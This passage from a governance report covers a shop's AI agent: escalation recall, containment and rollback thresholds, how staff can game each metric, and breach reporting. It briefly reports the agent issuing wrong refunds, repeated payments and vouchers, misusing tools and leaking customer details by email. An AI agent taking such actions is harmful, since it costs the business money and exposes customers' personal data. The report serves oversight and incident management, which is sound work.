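| Incident classes | All incidents, by primary code | Agreement between two coders | Security lead | Second incident with the same cause: withdraw the permission until staff fix it |
| Detection and containment times | Incidents | Harmful actions before containment | Manager on duty | Eight refunds without a parcel in half an hour: remove the payment tool |
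| Rollback time | Incidents that a new version caused | Result of the latest drill | Release engineer | Errors clearly more frequent than in the old version: restore the old version |

The shop chose these thresholds itself, and a bank would probably set stricter ones. The recall trigger uses the lower limit of the interval because a false alarm only gives the clerks some extra work. If the clerks had stopped 155 of the 200 planted actions, recall would be 77.5%, still above the floor. But the interval would run from 71% to 83%, so the shop could no longer show that it met its standard.

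A single incident that injures someone is reason enough to stop, even in a quarter with a record low incident rate, so a trigger should not be based on an interval for that rate.

### How each figure can be gamed

Staff who are judged by a figure have a motive to improve it without improving the agent. Blameless, which sells incident-management software, warns that people may keep quiet about problems or misreport data, especially when bonuses depend on the result. De Vesine and Luck, of the software company Datadog, argue that mean recovery times and raw incident counts create perverse incentives, but that engineers can't just tell managers to stop measuring and have to offer them something better.

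Escalating everything is the easiest way to get perfect recall on paper. If the agent referred all 50,000 tasks to the clerks, every dangerous action would reach a person. At two minutes each, the referrals would take about 1,670 hours instead of 50, which is full-time work for nearly four clerks. Precision would fall sharply, and tired clerks would probably approve many of the dangerous actions anyway. The report therefore includes precision and counts only actions that the process stopped towards recall.

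A team under pressure to escalate less can write broader permission rules or inflate the number of tasks it counts. If the software began to log each customer's request as two tasks, one for the payment and one for the email, the escalation rate would fall from 3% to 1.5% even though the number of escalations stayed the same.

Recall depends on how hard the planted actions are. Suppose half of the 200 were easy and half were hard, and the process stopped 98 of the easy ones and 72 of the hard ones. If the test had 180 easy items and 20 hard ones instead, recall would be about 95% even though the process had not improved. Someone outside the clerks' team should therefore choose the items and keep the mix constant from quarter to quarter.

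Managers can lower the reported incident rate by reclassifying incidents. The shop cancelled the nine vouchers before anyone spent them, so a manager might call that incident a near miss, and then describe the overpayments as an ordinary pricing error. The rate would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 per 10,000. To prevent this, the report can show incidents and near misses side by side and have an outsider review every downgrade. A manager might also code an incident as "hijacked by an attacker" because that sounds less embarrassing than "tool misuse". This is harder to do if two people code each incident, one of them from another department.

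Splitting incidents makes response times look better. If the shop recorded the 11 repeated payments as 11 incidents, each detected in 6 minutes, the median detection time would drop from 2 hours 50 minutes to 6 minutes and the mean from 55 hours to 16. But the incident count would rise from four to 14, so a board that saw both figures would notice. Merging incidents to lower the count makes response times look worse.

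Rootly, another seller of incident software, points out that engineers with a target for acknowledging alerts will acknowledge them quickly but not necessarily deal with them. Staff can also declare containment or rollback complete too early, unless they must support each reported time with a log entry. A team could avoid reporting a rollback by shipping the old version again as a "new" one, which a comparison of the two versions would reveal.

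### What the board needs each quarter

Directors need the one-page report, the same figures for at least the previous four quarters, and a note of any definition that has changed. Totals for the year are more useful to them than the latest quarterly movement, because a change from four to nine proves little. They also need a short account of the worst incident in plain words. This quarter, that is the email leak, which affected more people than the other three incidents combined could have, and which no existing check was designed to catch.

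The board should also learn where the shop missed its own limits. Containing the leak took 50 minutes against a limit of 30, because the manager on duty lacked permission to switch off the email tool. Granting that permission costs almost nothing. A new check on outgoing emails costs more, and the board has to decide whether it is worth the money.

### What a regulator needs after one event

The email leak is also a personal data breach, so the GDPR's 72-hour reporting deadline probably applies. The data protection authority has to decide whether particular people need protection, so it needs to know what data went out, to how many people, between which times, whether the leak has stopped, what the likely consequences are and what the shop has done about them. An incident rate of 0.8 per 10,000 tasks is of little use for that decision. Staff should also have the saved faulty version and its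 logs ready in case the authority asks for them.

Sampling can still help with the first report, because staff may not be able to check every email within 72 hours. Suppose the faulty version had sent 4,900 emails. In the first two days, staff check a random 500 and find another customer's details in 22, or 4.4%. The Wilson interval is 2.9% to 6.6%, so the shop can report that the leak affected roughly 140 to 320 customers. When staff have checked the rest, they can replace the estimate with the exact figure of 212.
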